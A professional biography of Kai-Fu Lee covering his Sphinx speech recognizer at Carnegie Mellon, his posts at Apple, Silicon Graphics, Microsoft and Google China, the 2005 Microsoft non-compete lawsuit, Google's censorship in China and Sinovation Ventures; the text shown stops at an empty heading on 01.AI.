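# Kai-Fu Lee: a professional biography, from speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon to 01.AI

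## Education and the Sphinx speech recognizer, 1979–1990

Kai-Fu Lee (李开复, born in Taipei in 1961) is a computer scientist, technology executive, investor and author. He became known in 1988 for Sphinx, the speech recognizer he developed for his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He then held senior posts at Apple, Silicon Graphics, Microsoft and Google, and in 2009 he founded the Beijing venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. He still chairs the firm and also runs 01.AI, a Chinese company that builds AI models.

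| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1983 | Columbia University | BS in computer science |
| to 1988 | Carnegie Mellon University | PhD in computer science |
| 1988–1990 | Carnegie Mellon University | Assistant professor |
| 1990–1996 | Apple | Head of speech research, later vice president |
| 1996–1998 | Silicon Graphics | Vice president |
| 1998–2005 | Microsoft | Founding director of the Beijing research lab, later corporate vice president |
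| July 2005–September 2009 | Google | President of Google China |
| 2009–present | Sinovation Ventures | Founder and chairman |
| 2023–present | 01.AI | Founder and chief executive |

The degree dates follow a short biography by ChinaFile, and the months at Google come from the Chess Programming Wiki.

Lee moved to the United States in 1973 and went to high school in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to Wikipedia's article *Kai-Fu Lee*. He entered Columbia in 1979. In the podcast episode *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), he told the Carnegie Mellon professor Tom Mitchell that AI attracted him at Columbia because it looked like the final step toward understanding how the human brain works. John Kender, one of his Columbia advisers, had graduated from Carnegie Mellon and recommended him to Carnegie Mellon.

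### The speech problem at Carnegie Mellon

New doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon listened to every professor before choosing one. Lee chose Raj Reddy, who had worked on speech recognition since the 1960s. Lee had also considered language understanding and computer vision, but both seemed too large for one student on the slow, expensive computers of the time. Turning speech into text within a limited subject seemed more manageable.

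Speech recognition was still a hard problem. Speakers leave no gaps between words and slur the short ones. Voices and accents differ. A sound also changes with its neighbors. The vowels in "bat" and "cat" sound alike, but the consonants before them make them look different in a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in speech over time. Each word added to the vocabulary also gives the recognizer one more candidate to consider at every moment.

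A useful recognizer had to handle any speaker, continuous speech and a large vocabulary, and the systems of the early 1980s lacked at least one of the three. IBM and Dragon Systems, a company founded by the Carnegie Mellon graduates James and Janet Baker, worked on dictation with thousands of words. Users first spent hours reading a script aloud to train the machine on their voice, and then had to pause after each word when dictating. Bell Labs' telephone systems accepted any caller but recognized only the ten digits, mostly spoken one at a time.

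DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted all three at once. Its test task, "resource management", consisted of spoken queries about naval resources with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Lee remembers most of the effort going into expert systems, programs in which people write down a specialist's knowledge as rules. Here the specialist was Victor Zue of MIT, who could read a speaker's words from a spectrogram. Researchers reasoned that if a person could do that, the spectrogram contained the information and a machine could extract it.

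In DARPA's *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a March 1987 workshop, Alexander Rudnicky and two colleagues describe how Carnegie Mellon's system, Angel, found words. Other modules first labeled the individual sounds. The word finder then located the vowels, proposed words around them, and compared the labels with a dictionary of pronunciations. More than 150 rules had expanded the dictionary to cover variants, such as two ways of ending "Columbia". Lee recalls that the expert systems reached perhaps 50 or 60% word accuracy.

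Lee had already used machine learning in Bill, an Othello program that learned how to evaluate positions. He and Sanjoy Mahajan described it in a 1986 report listed by the Chess Programming Wiki. Programmers usually weighted the features of the board by hand. *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988) describes how Lee and Mahajan instead treated evaluation as classification, using Bayesian learning to estimate the probability of winning directly from the statistics of the features, including how they vary together. Columbia Engineering's *Great Minds in Engineering* credits Lee with the first AI to beat an Othello world champion, in 1988, but that claim needs a match record to support it. The well-documented defeat of a reigning champion came in 1997, when another program, Logistello, beat Takeshi Murakami six games to none.

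### Reddy's support, and the data and computers

The statistical alternative for speech was the hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, each producing sounds with learned probabilities. Lee learned about it from Peter Brown, a Carnegie Mellon graduate student about two years ahead of him who worked mostly at IBM under Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer. Lee says Brown kept IBM's methods to himself but taught him the general technique.

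Lee credits IBM with using HMMs first, but James Baker had also built an early HMM recognizer, called Dragon, at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s as Reddy's student. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) count it among the first systems to model speech this way. Other groups in the DARPA program also used HMMs. The 1987 workshop included HMM work from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Massachusetts company BBN had an HMM recognizer for continuous speech, although it needed training on each speaker.

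In Reddy's group, however, the method was out of favor. Lee recalls asking Reddy, his adviser, whether he could attack the DARPA task with HMMs, at first by himself, and being told, "I don't agree with you but I will support you". Reddy gave a similar account to the historian Hansen Hsu in *Oral History of Raj Reddy* (2021), saying that he and his colleagues were all "knowledge-based systems" people and that he had said of Lee's plan, "It may not work, but that's okay". He had given Baker much the same reply a decade earlier. Work on Angel continued alongside Sphinx, in keeping with Reddy's rule "when in doubt, sprout", which meant trying more than one approach when several were plausible and there was no way to choose between them. Reddy is less dependable on dates. He told Hsu that Lee arrived in 1985 or 1987, but in the *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Raj Reddy* (2018)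 he told John Markoff that it was 1981 or 1982, before Lee finished at Columbia in 1983.

Lee believed Jelinek's saying that there is no data like more data. He asked for more, and Reddy pressed DARPA to have more speech recorded for every group in the program. The expert-system builders used the group's workstations mainly to label spectrograms, which left most of the processing time free, and Lee remembers having about 20 "SPARCstations" to use. He must be misremembering the name, because Sun Microsystems introduced the SPARCstation on 12 April 1989, according to *Notes on Sun Product Announcements* (Moran, 1989), written two weeks later, and Lee's thesis dates from April 1988. He presumably used earlier workstations. The error doesn't affect his main point, that he had far more computing power than most speech researchers.

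### How Sphinx worked

A hidden Markov model (HMM) represents a speech sound as a short chain of states. At each time step, the model either stays in its current state or moves along the chain, and it produces an observable piece of sound, each with some probability. Because it can stay in a state for several steps, the same model fits slow and fast talkers. To recognize a sentence, the program searches for the word sequence W that maximizes P(X | W) × P(W), where X is the recorded sound. The HMMs supply P(X | W), the probability of the sound given those words, and a language model supplies P(W), based on which words are likely to follow others.

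*Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System*, a February 1989 workshop paper by Lee, Hon and Hwang, describes the whole processing chain. Sphinx sampled speech 16,000 times a second and analyzed a 20-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. It reduced each window to 12 coefficients describing the shape of the frequency spectrum, on a scale that approximates human hearing. Dr. Shikano, a visiting Japanese researcher, suggested the scale, and Lee recalls plugging in Shikano's signal-processing module.

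The next step turned these numbers into symbols. A codebook held 256 typical patterns, and Sphinx replaced the 12 coefficients with the number of the nearest one. A second codebook described how the coefficients were changing, by comparing the windows 20 milliseconds before and after the current one. A third covered loudness and its change. Every 10 milliseconds of speech thus became three symbols. Lee and his coauthors assumed the three were independent, so that the model could multiply their probabilities. The assumption is not strictly true, but it greatly reduces the data needed, because the model uses three tables of 256 probabilities instead of one table of nearly 17 million combinations.

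Sphinx had a hidden Markov model (HMM) for each of 48 phones, the basic sounds of English. The models' starting values came from TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which phoneticians had marked every sound. Further training required no hand marking. The training program joined phone models into words and words into sentences. The forward-backward algorithm then adjusted the models' probabilities to make the recorded speech as likely as possible, and two passes were enough.

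Forty-eight models are too few, because a phone varies so much with its surroundings. Lee dealt with this in two ways. The first was to give Sphinx a separate model for each of the 105 phones in 42 function words, such as "a", "the", "in" and "of", which are frequent and badly articulated. He later extended this to the phones in 12 common phrases such as "of the".

For all other words it used generalized triphones. A triphone is a model of a phone with one particular neighbor on the left and one on the right, such as the "p" in "speech" between "s" and a long "e". Richard Schwartz and colleagues at BBN had proposed triphones in 1985. The trouble was quantity: the task vocabulary contained 2,381 of them inside words alone, and many turned up too rarely in the training data for reliable estimates. Lee's procedure merged the similar ones:

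1. Train a model for every triphone and let each form its own cluster.
2. Find the two most similar clusters of the same phone and merge them.
3. Try moving single triphones from one cluster to another, and keep every move that helps.
4. Repeat until a stopping criterion is met.

Similarity was measured as the probability of the training data under two separate models divided by its probability under one merged model. Separate models always fit at least as well, so the ratio never falls below 1, and a value near 1 means that merging barely worsens the fit. Vowels after "b" and after "p", for instance, tend to end up in the same cluster. The number of clusters could then be set to suit the amount of training data. In trials with 30 to 105 training speakers, the best number of models rose with the number of speakers.

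Sphinx recognized speech using the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the best-scoring path to each state at each time step. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the sentence, even though the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Sphinx also dropped unpromising paths using beam search, which Reddy's student Bruce Lowerre had introduced at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s.

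In the interview with Mitchell, Lee calls modeling context across phones a fundamental new idea that other people did not have, but the 1989 paper credits triphones to BBN and the use of several codebooks to Vishwa Gupta and colleagues. The similarity measure drew on earlier work by Brown and another IBM researcher. Lee contributed the merging procedure, the function-word models and, above all, the work of making the parts function together for speakers the system had not been trained on.

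### What the tests showed

The training set held 4,200 sentences, 40 from each of 105 speakers. Lee tested on 150 sentences from 15 other people. LDC's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*, an outside record, confirms this design and adds two details that affect how to interpret the scores. All the speech in the thesis research was recorded, not live. When no grammar was used, Lee counted confusions between homophones as correct, reasoning that nothing could tell them apart.

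Word accuracy here means the percentage of words recognized correctly minus the percentage wrongly inserted. It means little without the perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the recognizer must choose among at each point. Formally, if a language model gives a sentence of n words the probability P, the perplexity is P to the power −1/n. With no grammar, any word may follow any other, and the perplexity equals the vocabulary size, 997. The "word-pair grammar" proposed by BBN listed the words that could legally follow each word and treated them as equally likely, which reduced perplexity to about 60. A bigram grammar, which also estimated how likely each one was, reduced it to 20.

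*An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports word accuracies of 71, 94 and 96% at perplexities of 997, 60 and 20. Lee remembers finding a 96% result one Saturday morning, after never reaching 90%. That result probably belongs to the easiest condition, perplexity 20, since he mentions a language model based on word probabilities.

By February 1989 the team had reached 96% with the harder word-pair grammar. Lee and colleagues list the successive versions, each adding one component to the version before:

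| Version | No grammar | Word-pair grammar |
|---|---|---|
| One codebook | 25.8% | 58.1% |
| Three codebooks | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| + word duration | 49.6% | 83.8% |
| + function words | 57.0% | 87.9% |
| + function phrases | 59.2% | 88.4% |
| + generalized triphones | 72.8% | 94.2% |
| + context across word boundaries | 77.9% | 95.5% |
| + corrective training | 81.9% | 96.2% |

With the word-pair grammar, the two extra codebooks brought the largest gain, more than 26 percentage points. Once the system was already fairly accurate, generalized triphones helped most, raising accuracy from 88.4% to 94.2% and halving the error rate. Modeling word duration improved accuracy without a grammar but slightly reduced it with one. These gains depend on the order in which the components were added, because later ones had fewer errors left to remove.

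The last two rows of the table show work done after the thesis. Extending triphones across word boundaries raised their number to 7,057, which the merging procedure cut to 1,000. Corrective training, adapted from a method by Brown and others at IBM, took sentences that the system had got wrong or nearly wrong and shifted the probabilities toward the right words. Lee, Hon and Hwang reported that the boundary models reduced errors by 24 to 44% across test sets and grammars. The results in the table give smaller reductions of 22% with the grammar and 19% without.

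The team had by then run the same 150 sentences many times, which could have tuned the design to those sentences, so two new sets served as a check. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes the June 1988 set as 300 sentences from 12 speakers. With the word-pair grammar, Sphinx scored 95.7% on that set and 93.9% on the February 1989 set. The February error rate of 6.1% was clearly worse than the 3.8% on the original sentences, but Sphinx still recognized more than nine words in ten. Without a grammar, it scored 78.1% and 76.4% on the new sets, getting roughly one word in four or five wrong.

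### First at what?

In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy described Sphinx, demonstrated in 1987, as the first system that could accurately recognize continuous speech from a large vocabulary by any speaker. Lee, then 26, made the same point to a reporter in the Associated Press' *New Computers Attack Language Barriers*: "It's the first system that has all these capabilities". Sphinx often gets credit for more than this. Huang and colleagues call it the first system to demonstrate speaker-independent speech recognition, which cannot be right as stated because, as Lee points out, Bell Labs already had recognizers that took digits from any caller.

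Sphinx was the first system to combine a large vocabulary, continuous speech and speaker independence with high accuracy, but only by a matter of months, as other groups were pursuing the same goal. In April 1988, the month of Lee's thesis, *1000-word speaker-independent continuous-speech recognition using hidden Markov models* (Murveit and Weintraub, 1988) presented a system from the research institute SRI that had the same three aims and also used hidden Markov models. By October 1989, several systems reached 90 to 95% accuracy on a task of this size and perplexity, according to *Acoustic Modeling of Subword Units for Large Vocabulary Speaker Independent Speech Recognition*, a Bell Labs paper by Chin-Hui Lee, Rabiner and colleagues.

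HMMs remained the standard for two decades. From about 2010, deep neural networks took over matching sounds to HMM states, and error rates fell sharply. Later systems dropped HMMs and used a single neural network to turn sound into text. Reddy told Markoff that the progress came entirely from a million times more computing power, which made it possible to train on huge amounts of data, and not from new speech algorithms. His account understates the contribution of neural networks, but it supports what Lee had asked for as a student.

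After his doctorate, Lee stayed at Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor. He turned his thesis, *Large-vocabulary speaker-independent continuous speech recognition* (1988), into a book, *Automatic Speech Recognition: The Development of the SPHINX System* (1989), and edited the collection *Readings in Speech Recognition* (1990) with Alex Waibel, another of Reddy's students. Meanwhile, the group moved Sphinx onto a purpose-built accelerator, which made real-time recognition possible. *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition*, which Lee coauthored with Huang, Alleva and others, reported error rates of 4.3% with the word-pair grammar and 19.9% without it on a new test set from June 1990. Lee left for Apple that year to turn speech recognition into products.

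## Apple, Silicon Graphics, Microsoft and Google, 1990–2009

### Apple: Casper, PlainTalk and Pippin

Apple hired Lee in 1990 as a principal research scientist, one of many speech researchers who joined the company around that time. Apple had already presented its goal in a video about the "Knowledge Navigator", an imaginary computer whose software agent talked with its owner. John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, credits the idea to the computer scientist Alan Kay, who expected speech recognition to become a key way of using computers.

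By early 1992 Lee had a prototype called Casper, which carried out spoken commands on a Macintosh. *Apple Developing Computer That Can Recognize Sounds* (West, 1992) reports that Sculley called it a "major breakthrough" at a conference in Monterey that March. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, reportedly admired how it handled natural phrasing and different speakers. Apple's spokesmen were more cautious, saying that Casper was many years from sale and used the most expensive memory chips available.

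Casper also appeared on *Good Morning America*, where the host, Joan Lunden, used it to program a video recorder. She had to say "Casper, accept program!" several times, according to Time's *The Machines Are Listening*. Sculley remembers the demonstration starting to fail, but says that a backup then worked perfectly and the audience never knew. The Time writer evidently noticed a problem, since the article described Casper as "slightly hard of hearing".

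The product reached customers in 1993, much sooner than the spokesmen had suggested. It was called PlainTalk and consisted of speech recognition, speech synthesis and the Casper interface (Lee, 1993, *The conversational computer*). Lee's colleague Strong (1993) explains in *CASPER* that it handled continuous speech in real time on a personal computer. Sphinx had needed a purpose-built accelerator to do this. The first Macintoshes to run PlainTalk, the Quadra 840AV and Centris 660AV, had a signal-processing chip that handled part of the processing.

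PlainTalk recognized spoken commands but could not take dictation. A user could open a file or start a program by saying its name if it was in the "Speakable Items" folder. Limiting users to a list of commands made recognition easier, much as a grammar had helped Sphinx. Early versions also let users control every menu by voice, but Apple later removed this feature because it used too much computing power and made recognition less reliable. Until Mac OS X, users had to choose a custom installation to get speech recognition, and Apple didn't add general dictation until 2012. The synthetic voices were more successful, and several from the 1990s are still in macOS.

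Lee's groups also worked on Pippin, a multimedia player and games console based on the Macintosh. Apple designed it and the Japanese toy company Bandai manufactured it. It went on sale in Japan and the United States in 1996. The American price was $599, about three times that of a Sony PlayStation. Americans bought 12,000 of the roughly 42,000 sold, and Bandai soon gave up on it. After Lee had left Apple, *PC World* included Pippin in a list of the 25 worst technology products of all time.

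### Silicon Graphics: Cosmo Software

In 1996 Lee joined Silicon Graphics, a maker of workstations for three-dimensional graphics. He spent a year as vice president of its Web Products division and another as president of Cosmo Software, the company's multimedia software unit. Cosmo made tools for VRML, a format for putting three-dimensional scenes on web pages, along with a browser plug-in for viewing them. Most home computers and modems of the time could not handle VRML well, and few websites adopted it.

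Silicon Graphics sold Cosmo in 1998 to Platinum Technology, a software company. Computer Associates bought Platinum the following year and did not develop the Cosmo products further. Lee had by then moved to Microsoft. Neither Pippin nor Cosmo had been a commercial success for him.

### Microsoft's Beijing laboratory

Microsoft hired Lee in 1998 to start Microsoft Research China, a laboratory in Beijing. It was the company's second basic-research facility outside the United States, according to Microsoft (2001). His main task was recruitment. He brought in Chinese researchers with established careers in America, including Ya-Qin Zhang from the Sarnoff laboratory in New Jersey and Hongjiang Zhang from Hewlett-Packard, and hired young graduates of Chinese universities to work with them. The lab also built ties with university departments and took in their students, which trained people it could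 later hire.

Lee ran the lab for two years before returning to the United States in 2000, when Ya-Qin Zhang took over. By October 2001 Zhang had about 100 researchers, and soon afterward Microsoft renamed the lab Microsoft Research Asia. In November 2003 the lab gained an Advanced Technology Center to turn inventions into products. Microsoft (2003) planned to staff the center with 80 engineers and developers in the first year. Microsoft's *Maturing Fast*, an article for the lab's fifth anniversary, reports that more than 70 of the lab's technologies had gone into products such as Xbox games and the Tablet PC.

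In June 2004 *MIT Technology Review* profiled Microsoft Research Asia as "The World's Hottest Computer Lab". The blogger dabydeena (2004) summarizes the article's figures in a post titled *MIT's Technology Review*: about $80 million spent, about 150 researchers, 750 published papers and hundreds of patents. Lee often cites the headline, and he deserves credit for the founding team and for persuading good people to come. But by then he had been gone for four of the lab's six years, and most of the growth the article describes took place under his successors.

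The website for Lee's book AI Superpowers makes the larger claim that the lab trained "the great majority of AI leaders in China", including technology or AI chiefs at Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Lenovo, Huawei and Haier. It names no one, and "great majority" would be hard to prove, but there are prominent examples. Ya-Qin Zhang and Wang Jian both joined the lab while Lee was director. Zhang became president of the search company Baidu. Wang, who joined in 1999, later founded Alibaba's cloud business and became the company's chief technology officer. Tang Xiao'ou, a co-founder of the facial recognition company SenseTime, did not arrive until 2005, so Lee had little direct part in the lab's influence on him.

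Lee began his American post in August 2000 as a vice president for research and development. He helped develop the search technology of MSN, Microsoft's internet service, including a tool for searching a user's own computer, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. His last title was vice president of the Natural Interactive Services division, which worked on speech and language. This experience mattered a great deal when he decided to leave, because Google competed with Microsoft in search and was also interested in language technology.

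### The move to Google

On May 7, 2005, Lee emailed Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, that he would like to talk if the company had "great ambitions for China". Steven Levy reproduces the email in *In the Plex*, excerpted in Fortune (2011). Jonathan Rosenberg, a senior vice president, urged his colleagues to "pursue him like wolves", and on May 27 Lee met the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The email shows that Lee contacted Google first, and Google's own lawyers later said the same. *Noncompetition Agreement Valid*, a law firm's summary (Whalen, 2005), states instead that Google contacted Lee first.

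Google's offer came to more than $10 million, a package the company itself called "unprecedented". A report of September 4 in the Taipei Times (2005) itemizes it from court documents:

| Part of the offer | Value |
|---|---|
| Signing bonus | $2.5 million |
| Bonus after one year | $1.5 million |
| Salary | $250,000 |
| 20,000 shares, if Lee stayed four years | $5.8 million at the September 2005 price |
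| Options on 10,000 more shares | Depended on the share price |

With four years of salary, this comes to $10.8 million before the options. Levy puts the total above $13 million. Google expected trouble, and InternetNews' *Microsoft/Google Drama Glamorous, Not Unexpected* (2005) reported that the company had agreed in advance to defend Lee in court and to pay him for 12 months if a judge kept him from working.

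Lee resigned on July 18, and Microsoft filed its lawsuit the same day. That date appears in Microsoft's own brief and in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a related case, *Google, Inc. et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2005), though many accounts give July 19, including Nagel (2005), *Microsoft Wins First Scrimmage Against Google in Employee Lawsuit*. In a brief filed jointly with Lee, Google (2005) said that Microsoft served him with the complaint minutes after he resigned and had sent Google a copy even earlier. Lee accepted Google's offer on July 19 and started work in California that day.

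### The non-compete agreement and both sides' case

In August 2000, Lee signed a non-compete agreement with Microsoft. He agreed that for one year after leaving, he would not do work that competed with any Microsoft product, service or project he had worked on or learned confidential information about. He also agreed not to recruit Microsoft's employees or disclose its secrets. Microsoft later sued Lee for breaking these promises and misusing trade secrets, and sued Google for interfering with the contract.

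Microsoft also argued that Lee would inevitably disclose what he knew. This argument, known as "inevitable disclosure," applies when a new job is so similar to the old one that the employee cannot do it without drawing on the former employer's secrets. An employer can win on this ground without waiting for a leak or proving that the employee intends one. The drawback is that the argument can work like a non-compete agreement, even for someone who never signed one. Google's lawyers pointed out that courts in California had rejected it for that reason. In Washington State, where Microsoft sued, Lee's signed promise gave the company a firmer basis for its case.

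Besides pointing to the similarity between Lee's old and new jobs, Microsoft alleged that he had sent Google confidential documents about Microsoft's China strategy a month before Google hired him, and had suggested sites for Google's Chinese office while still on Microsoft's payroll. Rosenberg's email, which said Lee would contribute "in ways that go substantially beyond China", also undercut Google's position that it wanted him to open a Chinese office and that this would not compete with his old work.

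Google replied that everything Lee had sent was already public. InternetNews' *Arguments End in Microsoft vs. Google* reports that Google described the main memo as mostly old and generic. Google also argued that Microsoft did little in China for the new center to compete with, and that the lawsuit was meant to intimidate a rival. As evidence, it submitted a sworn statement by Mark Lucovsky, a former Microsoft engineer. Lucovsky said that when Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, heard he was leaving for Google, Ballmer threw a chair and vowed to "kill" the company. Ballmer called this a "gross exaggeration". The story drew much attention but had little bearing on what Lee had promised or what he knew.

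The choice of court mattered because Washington enforces reasonable non-compete agreements, whereas California law has voided most of them since 1872. On July 21 Google and Lee therefore filed their own suit in California, asking the court to rule Lee's agreement unenforceable. They stressed that Google was a California company and that Lee now lived, voted and paid taxes there. Microsoft called this forum shopping, since Lee's contract specified Washington's law and courts. In its brief, Microsoft (2005) added that the agreement was narrow enough to stand even in California, because it left Lee free to work for Google in other fields. Google answered that the decisions Microsoft cited did not concern employment agreements.

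### The rulings and the settlement

Judge Steven Gonzalez of the King County Superior Court in Seattle issued a temporary restraining order on July 28. It barred Lee from working on products or services similar to those he had handled at Microsoft, including internet and desktop search. Gillespie reported for the Associated Press that the judge issued the order because Microsoft had a well-grounded fear that leaked trade secrets could hurt its business.

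The two companies then prepared unusually quickly for a fuller hearing. Lawyers questioned 14 witnesses under oath, including both chief executives, and Microsoft handed over the equivalent of more than 200,000 pages. Lee and Alan Eustace, Google's head of engineering, testified at the hearing on September 6 and 7.

On September 13 Gonzalez replaced the restraining order with an injunction that was to last until a trial in January 2006. It barred Lee from working on search, speech or natural language processing, and from setting budgets, pay or research direction at Google's planned Chinese center. He could open the center and hire people for it, as long as he took no one from Microsoft and used none of its confidential information. The timing helped Google because Chinese companies recruited students in the fall to start work the next summer. The Seattle Times' *Judge rules former Microsoft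 executive Lee can recruit for Google* (2005) noted that a ban on recruiting would have made Lee miss a whole season.

Gonzalez also found that Lee had misled Microsoft and had confused his duty to use its confidential information for Microsoft's benefit, not Google's. He considered the limits on Lee's future work reasonable but rejected two of Microsoft's arguments, according to Whalen's summary. Lee's duty of confidentiality about his work founding the Beijing lab had expired in August 2001. Although Microsoft described Lee as its "face" in China, his contract gave it no control over his public image or personal relationships. These findings allowed Lee to recruit using his reputation among Chinese students, which was much of what Google was paying for.

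Both companies said they were satisfied with the ruling. Microsoft (2005) called it a "victory" and noted that the injunction was broader than the July order. InternetNews' *Ruling Lets ex-Microsoft Exec Work at Google* quotes a post by Google's lawyer Nicole Wong, who wrote that Lee could do what the company had wanted. Microsoft did better on the law and on Lee's conduct, but Google got what it most needed that fall. techpartner.news' *Ex-Microsoft exec able to work for Google* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, offered to settle at once if Google accepted the injunction's terms for the remaining ten months of Lee's promise.

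On October 27 Judge Ronald Whyte put the California suit on hold because the Washington case was so far along, and because Google and Lee had admitted filing in California to get a California court. He called their argument for applying California law "colorable," meaning plausible enough to deserve a hearing, but said they could make it in Seattle.

Johnston (2005) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee and Google Settle With Microsoft* that Microsoft disclosed a settlement with Lee and Google on December 22, less than three weeks before the trial. The terms are confidential. Levy writes that the restrictions on Lee ended in 2006. They would have expired that July anyway, when his year ran out. No court reached a final judgment on the agreement or on the claim that Lee had misused trade secrets.

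### Building Google China

As president of Google China, Lee drew crowds on his recruiting tours. Eustace, who joined him on one, told Levy that 2,000 people would come to a university talk and that students pressed forward just to touch Lee. Some students forged tickets. Résumés had started arriving by the hundreds as soon as news of his appointment broke.

The engineers Lee hired had less freedom than their colleagues elsewhere. Google would not give them access to its production code, the software that runs its live services, so they could do little to improve existing products. Ben Luk, a Google manager, feared "a riot". Some suspected that executives in California who disliked the China policy had deliberately made the restrictions severe. The company also refused to store personal data in China, where the government could demand it, so it did not offer local versions of Gmail, Blogger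 or the photo service Picasa.

Google Suggest, which completes a search as the user types, was especially useful in China, because typing Chinese was laborious and people entered short queries. Levy writes that Google developed the feature first in China, but Kevin Gibbs, an engineer in the United States, launched it as an experiment in December 2004, before Lee joined. In April 2007 Google's rival Sohu accused it of copying data for a tool, built by the Chinese team, that turns romanized spelling into Chinese characters. Google admitted having used some outside data.

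At the end of Lee's tenure, in August 2009, Google had 36.2% of the Chinese search market. In January 2010 it had 31%, and Baidu had about 60%. The two Google figures may rest on different counts, so they do not prove that its share fell suddenly after Lee left. Google had become a substantial second in the market but was still far behind Baidu.

### Censorship and Google's withdrawal

Google opened google.cn on January 27, 2006, and removed search results to comply with Chinese censorship. It identified what to remove by testing foreign websites from computers inside China and blacklisting those it could not reach. Google told users when results were missing in a note at the bottom of the page. The uncensored google.com remained available, though the connection was often slow or broken.

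American critics said that the site violated Google's motto, "Don't be evil", and that the company was doing the government's censorship for it by compiling its own blacklist. Google conceded that removing results was inconsistent with its mission, but said that offering Chinese users no information, or a service too poor to be useful, would be worse. The notice supported this defense somewhat, since it at least showed users that censorship had taken place. The defense also depended on the predictions that obeying the rules would bring reliable service and that the rules would loosen over time.

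Soon after Google received its Chinese operating license in December 2005, officials declared it invalid. They were not sure whether Google was running an internet service or a news site, and foreigners could not operate news sites. Google negotiated for a year and a half before getting the license back in June 2007. Service then became steadier, but many Chinese users had already dismissed Google as an unreliable outsider.

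According to Levy, if a ministry demanded the removal of ten items, Google typically removed seven, and sometimes quietly restored them days or weeks later. A committee met every five months to check that the company was filtering no more than it had to. Jun Liu, an engineering director, called the process "trench warfare" and thought it was moving China toward democracy. Google fired its first head of government relations in China for giving officials iPods at the company's expense, which violated its policy and American anti-bribery law. She was dumbfounded when she was told in Lee's office, because such gifts were routine in Chinese business.

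Before the 2008 Olympics, the government also told Google to censor the Chinese-language version of google.com, which Chinese speakers used worldwide. Google stalled, and the demands continued after the Games. In June 2009 officials from three ministries summoned Lee and other executives to a hotel, typed words into google.cn and showed them that Google Suggest led to pornography. The executives blamed spammers. The officials said it was the third warning and that they would punish the company.

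Lee had already decided to leave by then, according to Levy. He announced his resignation on September 4, 2009, saying that Google China had a strong leadership team and that it was a good time to move on to his next project, a venture capital firm. Eustace credited him with greatly improving Google's services in China. Neither man gave censorship as a reason. Lee later defended China's general direction, which weighs against reading his departure as a judgment on Google's policy there.

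In December 2009 Google discovered that intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property and had tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It traced the attack to China. Brin argued that Google should stop censoring, Page sided with him, and Schmidt accepted the decision though he remained unconvinced. The company announced the decision on January 12, 2010, without warning its Chinese staff. On March 22 it closed the censored search service and redirected google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. At the end of June it replaced the automatic redirect with a link to avoid losing its license.

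In 2011 Lee told Levy that Google's troubles were "a perturbation" in a trend toward openness that had lasted 20 or 30 years. He expected China's next leaders, due to take over in less than two years, to be "more open" because many had studied in America or worked in business. He was wrong about internet policy. Google's share of Chinese searches had fallen to 1.7% by November 2013, and China blocked most of the company's services from May 2014.

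## Sinovation Ventures and 01.AI, 2009–2026

### From incubator to AI investor

On September 7, 2009, three days after announcing that he was leaving Google China, Lee introduced Innovation Works, a Beijing company to help Chinese startups. He announced $115 million in funding from backers including the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and YouTube co-founder Steve Chen. Hua Wang, who had headed business development at Google China, joined Lee as co-founder. 虎嗅's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), a critical profile on a Chinese business site, gives only $15 million for 2009. The firm's first regular fund dates from 2011, so the $115 million may have been what backers had pledged and the $15 million what they had paid in.

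Innovation Works began as an incubator. An incubator takes in founders who may have little more than an idea and gives them office space, advice and help with hiring and legal work, usually in return for part of the company. A venture fund raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in companies that are already operating, and pays the investors back when those companies are sold or go public. Each new company in an incubator needs more staff time, whereas a fund can invest ten times as much in a company with little extra work. According to 虎嗅, Lee moved away from incubation because the services took too much labor to support large funds and the returns their investors expected.

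The firm adopted the English name Sinovation Ventures in 2016. Its main funds, with the capital that investors committed, were:

| Year | Fund | Committed capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Dollar fund I | $180 million |
| 2012 | Dollar fund II | $275 million |
| 2012 | Yuan fund I | $48.5 million |
| 2016 | Dollar fund III | $207 million |
| 2016 | Yuan fund II | $380 million |
| 2018 | Dollar fund IV | $500 million |
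| 2018 | Artificial intelligence fund | $391 million |
| 2019 | Yuan fund III | $361 million |
| 2022 | Dollar fund V | $203 million |

虎嗅 puts the third dollar fund at $300 million, which fits better with the $675 million that Sinovation said it had raised for its two 2016 funds. The commitments in the table total about $2.5 billion. Sinovation's usual figure for assets under management, about $3 billion, dates from 2022.

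Sinovation turned toward AI in 2016, when it set up an Artificial Intelligence Institute with Lee as president. The institute's engineers assess startups before the firm invests and help them build AI systems afterward. This expertise was a selling point with Sinovation's investors, since few Chinese funds could judge the technology themselves. Sinovation had a Silicon Valley office from 2013 to 2019, but closed it because the US-China trade war had made American deals hard to get.

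Its investments have had mixed results. Wandoujia, an Android app store that started inside the incubator, raised $120 million in a round led by SoftBank in 2014, but Alibaba bought it two years later. Meitu, which makes photo-editing apps, went public in Hong Kong in 2016. The question-and-answer site Zhihu went public in New York in 2021, and its shares lost most of their value within two years. Megvii, a facial recognition company, was one of the firm's early AI investments. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2019, its plan to list in Hong Kong failed, and in 2024 it withdrew an application to list in Shanghai.

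### The founding of 01.AI

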